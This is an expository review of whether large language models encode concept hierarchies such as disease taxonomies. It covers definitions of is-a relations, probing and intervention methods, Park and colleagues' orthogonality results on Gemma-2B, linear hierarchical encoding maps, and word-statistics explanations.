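# Whether language models represent concept hierarchies, and how this is tested, with medical categories as the main case

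## What it means for a model to represent a hierarchy

A concept hierarchy, or taxonomy, orders concepts from general to specific. Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, and pneumonia is a kind of lung disease. Hospitals depend on such orderings. For example, a search for patients with lung disease should also return those whose records mention only viral pneumonia. Large language models do not start out with such an ordering. They learn from text, mainly by predicting what comes next. Some of that text states that one thing is a kind of another ("pneumonia is a lung disease"), but it also contains many words that merely appear together. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn the ordering or only the associations between words. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because "hierarchy" and "represent" can each mean several things.

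### Is-a, instance-of and part-of

Neighbours in the disease chain stand in the is-a relation, which linguists call hypernymy. The broader term (pneumonia) is the hypernym and the narrower one (viral pneumonia) is the hyponym. *Relations in biomedical ontologies* (Smith, Ceusters and colleagues, 2005) defines the relation for people who build ontologies, the formal catalogues of classes and links that biologists and clinicians use to label data. Class C is a C₁ if every individual that is an instance of C at a time t is also an instance of C₁ at t. For example, any illness that is a viral pneumonia on Tuesday is a pneumonia on Tuesday. Without the time index, "adult is a child" would be true, since every adult was once a child. Inclusion is not enough by itself, because Smith and colleagues admit only links between genuine scientific classes. Every bacterium in a particular Petri dish is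 a bacterium, but "bacterium in this Petri dish" is not a biological kind, so it does not qualify.

The instance-of relation links an individual to a class. For example, one patient's current illness may be an instance of viral pneumonia. It is not a narrower kind of pneumonia, and it cannot have instances of its own. Machine-learning papers often use "instance of" loosely for links between classes, so readers have to check which relation a test covers.

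Part-of is a different relation from is-a, since a lobe is part of a lung but not a kind of lung. Smith and colleagues' definition of part-of between classes has an "all-some" form, in which every C is part of some C₁. This doesn't mean that every C₁ has a C as a part. In their example, menopause is part of ageing, though much ageing happens without menopause. The name "lung disease" can cause confusion, because pneumonia is a kind of lung disease and occurs in a lung, but no chain of is-a links leads from pneumonia to lung.

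The people who build these resources have conflated the relations for decades. *What is-a is and isn't*, an early analysis of knowledge-representation systems, listed the common readings of the is-a link and suggested breaking it into its components. Before 2004, the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing genes and their products, allowed at least three readings of "part of", so three of its four published rules for reasoning with the hierarchy were logically wrong.

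WordNet matters more for language models, because most general tests use it as their answer key. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and joins the sets by relations such as hyponymy and part-whole. For example, sugar maple is a hyponym of maple, maple of tree, and tree of plant. Early versions used the same "is a" link for classes ("a heroine is a woman") and instances ("Rosa Parks is a woman"). In *WordNet Nouns*, Miller and Hristea (2006) report checking 24,073 candidate synonym sets by hand to separate the two, and tagging 7,671 as instances. Some cases took judgement. They decided that Tylenol is a class and not an instance of acetaminophen, for example, because a person can take two Tylenol. WordNet mostly covers everyday vocabulary, so tests on medicine need other answer keys. These include SNOMED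 CT, a clinical terminology in which a concept may have several parents, and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gives each entry one main place.

### What turns a set of links into a hierarchy

A set of is-a pairs forms a hierarchy only if the pairs fit together in certain ways, each of which sets them apart from mere association. Pneumonia and cough, for example, are closely associated, but neither is a kind of the other.

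Is-a links have a direction. Every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, but the reverse is false, because bacteria cause pneumonia too. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, write the rule as

TypeOf(A, B) ⇒ not TypeOf(B, A).

Association has no such direction. The co-occurrence count for "pneumonia" and "cough", or how often they appear near each other, is the same whichever word is taken first. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two word vectors point the same way, is also symmetric. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out that no symmetric measure can distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "an animal is a dog".

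The links are also transitive, so if A is a B and B is a C, then A is a C. Viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and pneumonia is a lung disease, so we can infer that viral pneumonia is a lung disease even if nobody has written it down. Associations don't support this kind of inference. Pneumonia is associated with cough, cough with syrup, and syrup with pancakes, but pneumonia is not associated with pancakes.

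A hierarchy also has levels. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023) count the steps between concepts in a taxonomy and name four relations. For viral pneumonia, the parent is pneumonia, one step up, and the ancestor is lung disease, two steps up. Bacterial pneumonia is a sibling because it has the same parent, and allergic asthma would be a far relative because it shares the ancestor but not the parent. From these relations they derive six inequalities that a model's internal distances should satisfy. For example, a concept should be closer to its parent than to its ancestor, and closer to a sibling than to a far relative. The inequality that puts the ancestor nearer than the sibling is less well founded, because they found no support for it in earlier work and chose the order themselves. They are right to criticize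 previous tests, since a test that covers only parent-child pairs could give a perfect score to a model that doesn't represent siblings or levels.

Finally, properties pass down the links. In the notation of Shani and colleagues,

TypeOf(A, B) and R(B) ⇒ R(A),

where R is any property. Pneumonia inflames lung tissue, so viral pneumonia does as well. A cough inherits nothing from pneumonia, however often the two words meet. The rule has well-known exceptions (penguins are birds, birds fly), and medicine supplies awkward ones. "Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics" is a fair general statement, and it fails for viral pneumonia, because antibiotics do nothing against a virus. Strictly, only what holds for every pneumonia passes down to the narrower kinds, while what holds for the typical case may not. A test that ignores this will mark a correct medical answer as an error.

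The distinction between kind and association is clear in principle but hard to draw in data, because concepts joined by is-a links are usually associated too. "Pneumonia" and "lung disease", for example, appear together in many sentences, so a model could place them close together whether it had learned a taxonomy or only word counts. Evidence that distinguishes these cases has to come from the direction of the links, the levels of the hierarchy, or consequences that the training text never states.

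### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a long disease name may take several. The model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and revises it layer by layer.

The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the revision at layer ℓ as

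h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the result. That is how the hidden state at "pneumonia" can come to carry something of the "viral" that stood before it.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token has an unembedding vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Unembedding vectors don't change with the input as hidden states do, so they are convenient for studying how a model arranges its vocabulary in general.

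A probe is a small classifier or linear map trained to extract some piece of information from these vectors. A researcher might collect hidden states for several hundred disease names, fit a probe that predicts each disease's parent category, and then test it on names left out of the training data. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple method can extract.

In an intervention, researchers delete a direction from a hidden state, or add one, and check whether the output changes as expected. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for example, adds the difference between two concept vectors and examines which token the model predicts next.

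Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal role.

Behavioural tests use only the model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to pieces of text. Shani and colleagues asked GPT models yes/no questions about whether one everyday thing is a type of another, and gave older models a sentence with a blank to fill. Such tests are easy to run and quick to repeat, but a good score does not show how the model produced the answers.

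### Readable, used, respected

"The model represents the hierarchy" can mean three things. It can mean that a person with access to the model's vectors can recover the hierarchy from them, or that the model uses the hierarchy in its computation. It can also mean that the model's answers are consistent with the hierarchy, so that it affirms that viral pneumonia is a lung disease, denies that every pneumonia is viral, and correctly applies the properties of a broad category to the narrower ones within it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

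Suppose a probe recovers both the parent and the ancestor of "viral pneumonia" from its hidden state. A researcher then deletes the directions the probe used, and the model still answers questions about viral pneumonia exactly as before. The probe could recover the hierarchy, but the model's answers did not depend on the deleted directions.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models, with two layers and one attention head, on strings of nested brackets. The correct hierarchy in these strings is known exactly, because the depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing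 bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. The models may still make some use of the depth and distance directions, since further interventions suggested that these help to compute where attention goes. The task also amounts to finding one matching token, which may favour attention over other mechanisms.

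A related group got the opposite result on a different task. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, had language models work through artificial trees. They found small sets of directions that encoded depth and distance, and showed that the models' performance depended on them. Neither study deals with hierarchies of kinds, such as kinds of disease. Together they suggest that whether a model uses a readable hierarchy varies with the task, and that finding out requires intervening on the model.

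Earlier studies found this gap with simpler properties. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information such as part of speech from a model's vectors, measured how well the model still predicted words, and concluded that high probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered linguistic properties even from models that could not use them for their task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements into features, and found that the features closest to the probe's direction often did not change the model's behaviour. Taking into account how active the features were when choosing them flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing them by closeness to the probe's direction.

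A model can also use a hierarchy and still give answers that violate it. It might use the link from pneumonia to lung disease to complete "viral pneumonia damages the", and an intervention could confirm this. Asked whether every pneumonia is viral, the same model might answer yes because some other association in the question has a stronger effect. Researchers who claim that a model uses a link therefore always need to specify the task, since the link can affect the output for one prompt but not another.

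Measurements of this exact case are hard to find, but *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a closely related one. When a model had picked the wrong candidate, a probe on its final layer still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. The right candidate was therefore readable but not reflected in the answer, though we cannot tell from a probe alone whether the model had made some use of it before answering wrongly.

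Correct answers also do not prove that a model represents a hierarchy. A model could pass any test built from well-known links by storing "pneumonia is a lung disease" and "viral pneumonia is a lung disease" as two separate sentences, without deriving one from the other.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can also get the property wrong. The first two criteria correspond to readable and used. The third, misrepresentation, covers errors inside the model, as when a hidden state marks a case as viral although the text describes a bacterial infection. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds this idea helpful because,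 if a network internally treats two different facial expressions as the same, that may help explain why it then gives the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects to tying the definition to a task, because that makes the definition less general. For testing disease categories, however, tying it to a task helps more than it hurts, since the evidence on use differs so much between tasks.

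There are three competing views of what models contain. The linear-structure view, developed by Park and colleagues, is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its vector space, and is-a links as geometric relations between those directions. The word-statistics view, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) defends, is that the geometry is real but arises from which words appear near each other, and that exact concept directions are not needed to explain it. The separate-facts view is that a model recalls individual statements such as "pneumonia is a lung disease" and does not use a hierarchy to infer new ones.

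## The view that models encode hierarchy as linear structure

On the linear-structure view, a model's vector for "mammal" is its vector for "animal" plus a second vector perpendicular to the first. Each further step down the taxonomy adds another perpendicular vector. A researcher could then work out which concepts fall under which by measuring the angles between the model's concept vectors.

The view grew out of the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Earlier work made the idea precise for concepts that have contrasting pairs of words. "Man" and "woman" differ in the same way as "king" and "queen", so the difference between the vectors in each pair gives a direction for male versus female. Most concepts in a taxonomy have no such pairs. For example, there is no word for a dog that isn't an animal. Park,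 Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the hypothesis to these concepts and derived the geometry a hierarchy should have.

### How adding a vector changes the odds

Park and colleagues deal only with the model's last step, where it scores every token in the vocabulary. Write h for the final hidden state and u_y for the unembedding vector of token y. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

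P(y) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ exp(h · u_y′),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = h · (u₁ − u₀).

Adding a vector v to the hidden state therefore shifts the log odds of y₁ against y₀ by v · (u₁ − u₀), regardless of the input text.

The raw vectors are a poor guide to angles between concepts. Unembedding vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates are correlated, so two unrelated concepts can seem to overlap. Whitening removes these differences:

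g_y = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u_y − ū),

where ū is the average unembedding vector and Cov(u) is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The hidden state gets the opposite transformation, so every score stays the same apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax. After this step, hidden states and tokens can share one space.

Park and colleagues call the dot product in this space the causal inner product. It should be zero for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. Other researchers use it to measure how separate two concepts are. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign of separability and larger values as a sign of some remaining association.

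### Why the parent is perpendicular to the step down

Park and colleagues require that adding a concept's vector to the hidden state raise the probability of that concept without affecting unrelated concepts or the choice within the concept. For example, adding an "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. If it changed those odds, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". They define "within" by sets of words, so mammal is narrower than animal because every mammal word is also an animal word.

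"Dog" and "sparrow" are both animal words, so adding the animal vector must not change the odds between them. By the formula above, v_animal · (g_dog − g_sparrow) has to be zero, which means that both words have the same dot product with the animal vector. The same holds for every other animal word, so none counts as more of an animal than another. All non-animal words also share a value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of the animal vector so that its square equals the value for animal words, b_animal. Concept vectors need definite lengths before they can be added or subtracted, and the rest of the argument depends on subtraction.

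Now take the child-minus-parent vector, v_mammal − v_animal. Its dot product is b_mammal − b_animal with mammal words, −b_animal with other animal words, and zero with everything else. Adding it favours mammals over other animals, which is a choice within "animal", so the animal vector must leave that choice alone. In the whitened space this means that the two vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal:

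v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

This is the main part of their Theorem 8, called hierarchical orthogonality. The theorem also covers contrasts between siblings, so the animal vector and the contrast v_animal − v_plant are both perpendicular to v_bird − v_mammal. Successive steps down a chain, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are also perpendicular to each other.

The last step of the proof depends on the choice of inner product. The dot product between a concept vector and a token stays the same under any invertible transformation of the two spaces, because the changes cancel, but the dot product between two concept vectors can change. The model's probabilities also stay the same, so we can't determine from its outputs alone that whitening is the right transformation. Park and colleagues found that without whitening, the parent and child-minus-parent vectors were no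 longer perpendicular. Their result is therefore about the whitened space, and a critic who rejects whitening could accept all their measurements and still doubt that the right angles are meaningful.

### A small example with numbers

Suppose that the whitened space has three dimensions and the vocabulary has three words:

dog = (2, 2, −2), sparrow = (2, −2, 2), oak = (0, 0, 0).

Let the concept vectors be

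animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 2, 0), bird = (2, 0, 2).

The animal vector has a dot product of 4, its own squared length, with both "dog" and "sparrow", and 0 with "oak". The mammal vector has a dot product of 8 with "dog" and 0 with the other two words. The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector, as the theorem requires.

Some text gives the hidden state (0, 0.25, 0). The scores are 0.5 for "dog", −0.5 for "sparrow" and 0 for "oak", which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 51%, 19% and 31%, so "dog" is 2.7 times as likely as "sparrow". If we add half the animal vector, the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 69%, 25% and 6%. "Oak" loses most of its probability, but "dog" is still 2.7 times as likely as "sparrow".

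Suppose instead that the animal vector pointed slightly towards mammals, say (2, 0.5, 0). Adding half of it would make "dog" 7.4 times as likely as "sparrow". The vector would no longer be perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal, so adding it would change the relative probabilities of different animals as well as the overall probability of an animal word.

The example also shows how this geometry could meet the conditions that separate a hierarchy from mere association. The link has a direction because the parent vector is perpendicular to the step down to the child, while the child vector is not perpendicular to the step back up (mammal · (animal − mammal) is −4). Levels correspond to length because each perpendicular step makes the vector longer (the squared length is 4 for animal and 8 for mammal). The link is transitive because a vector for "dog" as a category would contain the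 whole mammal vector, which contains the whole animal vector. Siblings such as mammal and bird resemble each other (their cosine similarity is 0.5) because they share their parent's vector.

Park and colleagues represent a set of sibling categories, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, by the figure whose corners are the category vectors. If the model can give the categories any combination of probabilities, the figure has to be a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four). If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it couldn't make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. By the theorem, the edges of the triangle are perpendicular to the animal vector.

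### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model is unlikely to have exact vectors of this kind. They expected the dot products of animal words to scatter around one value and those of other words around zero, with a clear gap between the two groups. They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with two billion parameters, a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions.

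They took their concepts from WordNet. Each concept's words were those in its own synonym set and in every set below it, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction along which the members of a group cluster together and are separated from everything else.

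For each concept they fitted the vector on 70% of the words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The test value for a word is

(g_y · v_w) / |v_w|²,

which should be 1 if the word belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The average for the training words is 1 by construction, so only the held-out words tell us anything. For most concepts the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday", the held-out words fell to about 0. That rules out the possibility that the method would find a vector for any list of words at all. Results for verbs were similar, as were those for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

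This is good evidence that a single direction can pick out a category in the final layer, but weaker evidence for hierarchy, since directions for "animal" and "mammal" could exist without any special angle between them. The researchers therefore measured the angles. The cosine similarity between concept vectors followed distances in the WordNet hierarchy, and the cosine between each parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, meaning the two were nearly perpendicular. Nearly right angles are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and overlap between the word sets can produce them too, so the interpretation depends on controls with shuffled vectors and randomly chosen parents, which a later section examines.

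Park and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a parent contrast, the difference between two parent vectors such as animal minus plant, to the hidden state. They scaled the contrast to length 1 and calculated how far adding it shifted the log odds between pairs of words. They report three cases, with the standard deviation across word pairs after the ± sign.

| Contrast added | Shift in that contrast | Contrast one branch down | Shift in that contrast |
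|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, as the theory predicts. Ideally, the shift would be zero for every pair, but the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often rise or fall by a factor of two or three.

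Although these figures come from an intervention, they are also less independent of the earlier tests than they might seem. The shift equals v · (g₁ − g₀) for any text, so the researchers could calculate it from the model's weights without running the model on any text. They had also fitted these vectors on the full word lists, including the words they then used to measure the shifts. The table therefore confirms the expected consequences of the geometry, but it does not show that Gemma's representation moves along an "animal" direction when the model processes a sentence about animals.

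Two further limits matter for medicine. The whitening method works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. Their approach also requires concepts whose members are single tokens, because only tokens have unembedding vectors. Most names in a disease classification, such as "viral pneumonia", are longer than one token.

They do not try to explain why linear representations exist. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers an explanation based on word statistics, which the next section covers.

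Separate features for animal, mammal and bird are hard for a sparse autoencoder to distinguish because their vectors overlap so much. Park and colleagues suggest learning "animal" first and then the steps down from it to "mammal" and "bird". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), by other researchers, builds on the result with a similar design, in which a parent feature marks whether the topic is dogs and a small attached subspace distinguishes the breeds.

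### Concepts as bundles of attributes

Park and colleagues define a category by the words that belong to it. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the attributes that make something a member. In Xiong's account, linear directions represent attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs, and each attribute has a threshold. A concept is the region of the space where all its attributes pass their thresholds. A narrower concept adds attributes to those of a broader one, so its region lies inside the broader concept's region.

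Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o listed the relevant attributes and marked which concepts had them. Xiong then estimated a direction for each attribute and measured how strongly each concept expressed it. One concept counts as falling under another to the extent that it expresses the other's prominent attributes. This score is asymmetric, so it can distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "an animal is a dog".

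The method's best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 77.1, on animals with Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler version based on group averages scored 66.7, and random directions scored 47.3. With Mistral-7B on plants, however, the method scored 57.1, below the 60.5 for group averages. Larger Llama-3 models, up to 70 billion parameters, did only slightly better on physical things but much better on events and cognition.

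Xiong averaged last-layer hidden states over the tokens of a name, so the method can handle names of several words. It also suits medical terminologies because it allows a concept to have several parents. Viral pneumonia, for example, is both a pneumonia and a viral infection. Park and colleagues' theorem also allows several parents, but their tests used only one where WordNet gave several. The drawback of using attributes is that typical ones have exceptions. If the ability to fly is an attribute of birds, as in Xiong's illustration, penguins fall outside the category.

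### Linear maps inside the model

None of this shows what happens in the middle layers, where a model does most of its processing. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, addresses both these layers and the multi-token names. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), adapts a technique from *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023).

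The technique treats a relation as a map between vectors. For the sentence "Osaka is part of Japan", s is the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer, and o is the average hidden state over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. Between the two lies a complicated computation, which the technique approximates by a linear one:

R(s) = W s + b.

For each example, a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian gives how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. W is the average of these matrices over a handful of examples, and b is the average of what is left over.

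The next step is to run the map backwards, from the parent to the child. A full inverse would amplify noise along directions where W has almost no effect, so the researchers keep only the k strongest directions and invert those. This gives a low-rank pseudo-inverse, W†. The vector for a parent concept c is then

d_c = average of W†(o − b) over examples whose parent is c,

scaled to length 1. We can think of d_japan as the direction in which the hidden states of Japanese places tend to point.

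Chanin and colleagues tested this on a few dozen kinds of relation, such as which country a city is in. They compared the vectors with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, trained directly on the hidden states. With Llama2-7b, the vectors identified the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for the SVM. Swapping one vector for another made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the SVM.

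Sakata and colleagues add a separate map for each level and each domain, which allows comparisons between levels and between subject areas. For example, one map goes from city to country and another from country to region. They trained each map on eight examples and averaged the results over five random draws.

Their five domains were locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. They tested four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They split each domain at the top of the tree, so that the training and test examples came from different branches. For locations, they learned the maps from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. This is a harder test than holding out a few words at random, because the map has to work for parents that weren't used to train it.

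### What the maps recover and what they change

Sakata and colleagues report two scores. For Accuracy, they compare a child's hidden state with all the parent vectors and check whether the largest dot product belongs to the right parent. For Causality, they edit the child's hidden state in every layer:

h ← h + β |h| (d_new − d_old),

where β sets the strength of the edit. With "Paris is part of", they subtract the vector for France and add the one for Germany. The edit succeeds if Germany becomes more likely than France. It can therefore count as a success even when the model's top prediction is some third word.

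The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. Input averaging uses the mean hidden state of a parent's known children.

| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, input averaging | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, SVM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy, LHE | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
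| Causality, input averaging | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Causality, SVM | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Causality, LHE | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

LHE did best in every column, even though the SVM was trained on some of the test data. The researchers had to add that data because an SVM cannot predict a parent it never saw in training. The Causality scores also go further than Park and colleagues' interventions, because the edits here changed the model's predictions while it was processing a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B named India as the parent of Silvassa, an Indian city, but answered Japan after the edit. Other edits failed, including an attempt to turn the basketball player LeBron James into a tennis player, which left the prediction unchanged.

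Sakata and colleagues filtered their data in a way that favours high scores. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about the links and kept only the links it answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed more than half of the most specific research topics, leaving 1,959 of 4,464. The filter makes sense for studying how a model encodes the links it has learned. But it means that an Accuracy of 0.72 on organisms is the share of links the linear method recovered from among those the model already got right, not the share of a biological taxonomy that the model has learned.

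Good scores on single links also do not guarantee a consistent chain. The vectors placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India, but the higher links in that chain correctly led to Eastern Asia and Asia. They correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but then classified cetaceans as fish. Each level has its own map, and nothing in the method forces the levels to agree. A model that stored every link separately could also pass these tests if it stored them in a regular enough way.

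The hierarchies in the five domains also use different kinds of links. Locations are connected by part-of links. Lionel Messi is an instance of a soccer player, and Toyota is an instance of an automotive company. The links between organisms, such as panther, carnivore and mammal, are among the clearer examples of is-a links. Organisms are therefore the closest of the five domains to a classification of diseases, but none of the domains is medical. Every item also has just one parent, whereas a concept in SNOMED CT can have several.

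The results for Qwen3 14B were less favourable. On examples that all four models had answered correctly, its Accuracy on organisms was 0.80 but its Causality was only 0.12. The scores were 0.85 and 0.25 for persons, and 0.58 and 0.12 for research topics. The parent was readable, but editing the direction rarely changed the answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that drive this model's predictions may not be linear.

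The paper's additional results suggest that much of the weakness came from the prompt. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt that listed the possible parents. With plain sentences of the form "X is a Y" instead, Qwen3 14B's Causality rose from 0.12 to 0.47 on organisms and from 0.28 to 0.78 on persons. The list of options may have lowered the scores by giving the model other material to work from besides the edited word. With either prompt, though, input averaging, which is a simple average, did better than LHE's learned map at changing this model's answers on organisms and locations. With the plain sentences, it scored 0.54 against LHE's 0.47 on organisms and 0.79 against 0.71 on locations.

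### How much the domains have in common

The researchers keep k directions when they invert the map, and k roughly indicates how much of the hidden state the hierarchy occupies. Scores were highest when k was about 150 to 250, in models whose hidden states have between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was 160 out of 4,096, or about 4%. Sakata and colleagues describe the subspace as relatively low-dimensional, which is fair as a proportion of the hidden state, but it still has many more dimensions than a single "is-a" direction would.

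They next applied maps learned in one domain to another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The directions on which the maps depend also overlapped less between domains than within them. A map learned from locations might therefore still help a researcher read off the parents of organisms, but it would be of little use for changing them. Earlier work on probes found the same gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses. This gap also makes it risky to assume that results for animals or cities carry over to diseases, at least for interventions.

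Sakata and colleagues regard the similarity between domains as their main result. They argue that although the subspaces differ, the arrangement of concepts inside them is much the same. In two-dimensional plots, the concept vectors clustered by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and spread out by level within each branch.

They measured the similarity with persistent homology, a technique from topology. It places a ball around every point in a cloud and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls grow, they merge into clusters and sometimes form loops. A record of the sizes at which these events happen describes the shape of the cloud, and the Wasserstein distance compares two such records. With Llama 3.1 8B, distances between the hierarchical domains were typically between 0.3 and 2.5, while distances from those domains to nouns from ordinary texts, such as film reviews and programming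 questions, were around 4.3.

Part of the difference in shape between the hierarchical domains and the ordinary nouns could come from how the points were processed, whether or not the concepts form a hierarchy. The points for the hierarchical domains were concept vectors, which the researchers had passed through the low-rank inverse and averaged for each parent, while the points for the ordinary nouns were hidden states taken directly from the model. A fairer control would put some non-hierarchical relation, such as countries and their currencies, through the same steps. The finding that linear maps can recover the links in each domain has much better support than the claim that the domains share a common shape.

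### Nested features for animal species

A smaller piece of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that become active together in Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they took the most active features in every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity rose and fell together across the tokens. They then discarded features that are active in many kinds of text. The remaining features formed connected groups, which they call components.

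In an appendix they describe prompts about the class, order and family of 26 animals. The component for a species generally grew as the question became more specific. The features active for the class were a subset of those active for the order, which were a subset of those active for the family. This fits Xiong's picture, in which a narrower concept has all the attributes of the broader one and some of its own. When the researchers grouped the species by how many family-level features they shared, the groups matched the biological classes very well, with some notable mistakes at the levels of order and family.

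Deng and colleagues left this task out of their main results because Gemma 2 2B did not answer all the questions correctly, and because attempts to change its answers through these components worked poorly. The nesting might also arise only because naming an animal's family takes more features than naming its class. The larger component would then reflect a harder question rather than a lower place in a hierarchy.

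## The view that word statistics explain the structure

On the word-statistics view, models do have hierarchical geometry, but they can acquire it without any special way of handling categories. People mention birds and animals together more often than birds and plants, so a model trained on their writing will tend to place "bird" nearer to "animal" than to "plant". Many small differences like this together produce a geometry that reflects the taxonomy. Supporters of this view derive the geometry from patterns in the text, whereas Park and colleagues derived it from what a concept vector should do.

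### The inclusion hypothesis

Attempts to recover hierarchies from word counts are much older than large language models, and began with the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. That idea explains why "dog" resembles "cat", but not which of "dog" and "animal" is the broader term. In the early 2000s, computational linguists proposed a refinement called the distributional inclusion hypothesis. A broad word should occur in most of the contexts of the narrower words below it, while each narrower word should be absent from many of the broad word's contexts. For example, "barks" occurs with both "dog" and "animal", but "flies" occurs with "animal", not "dog".

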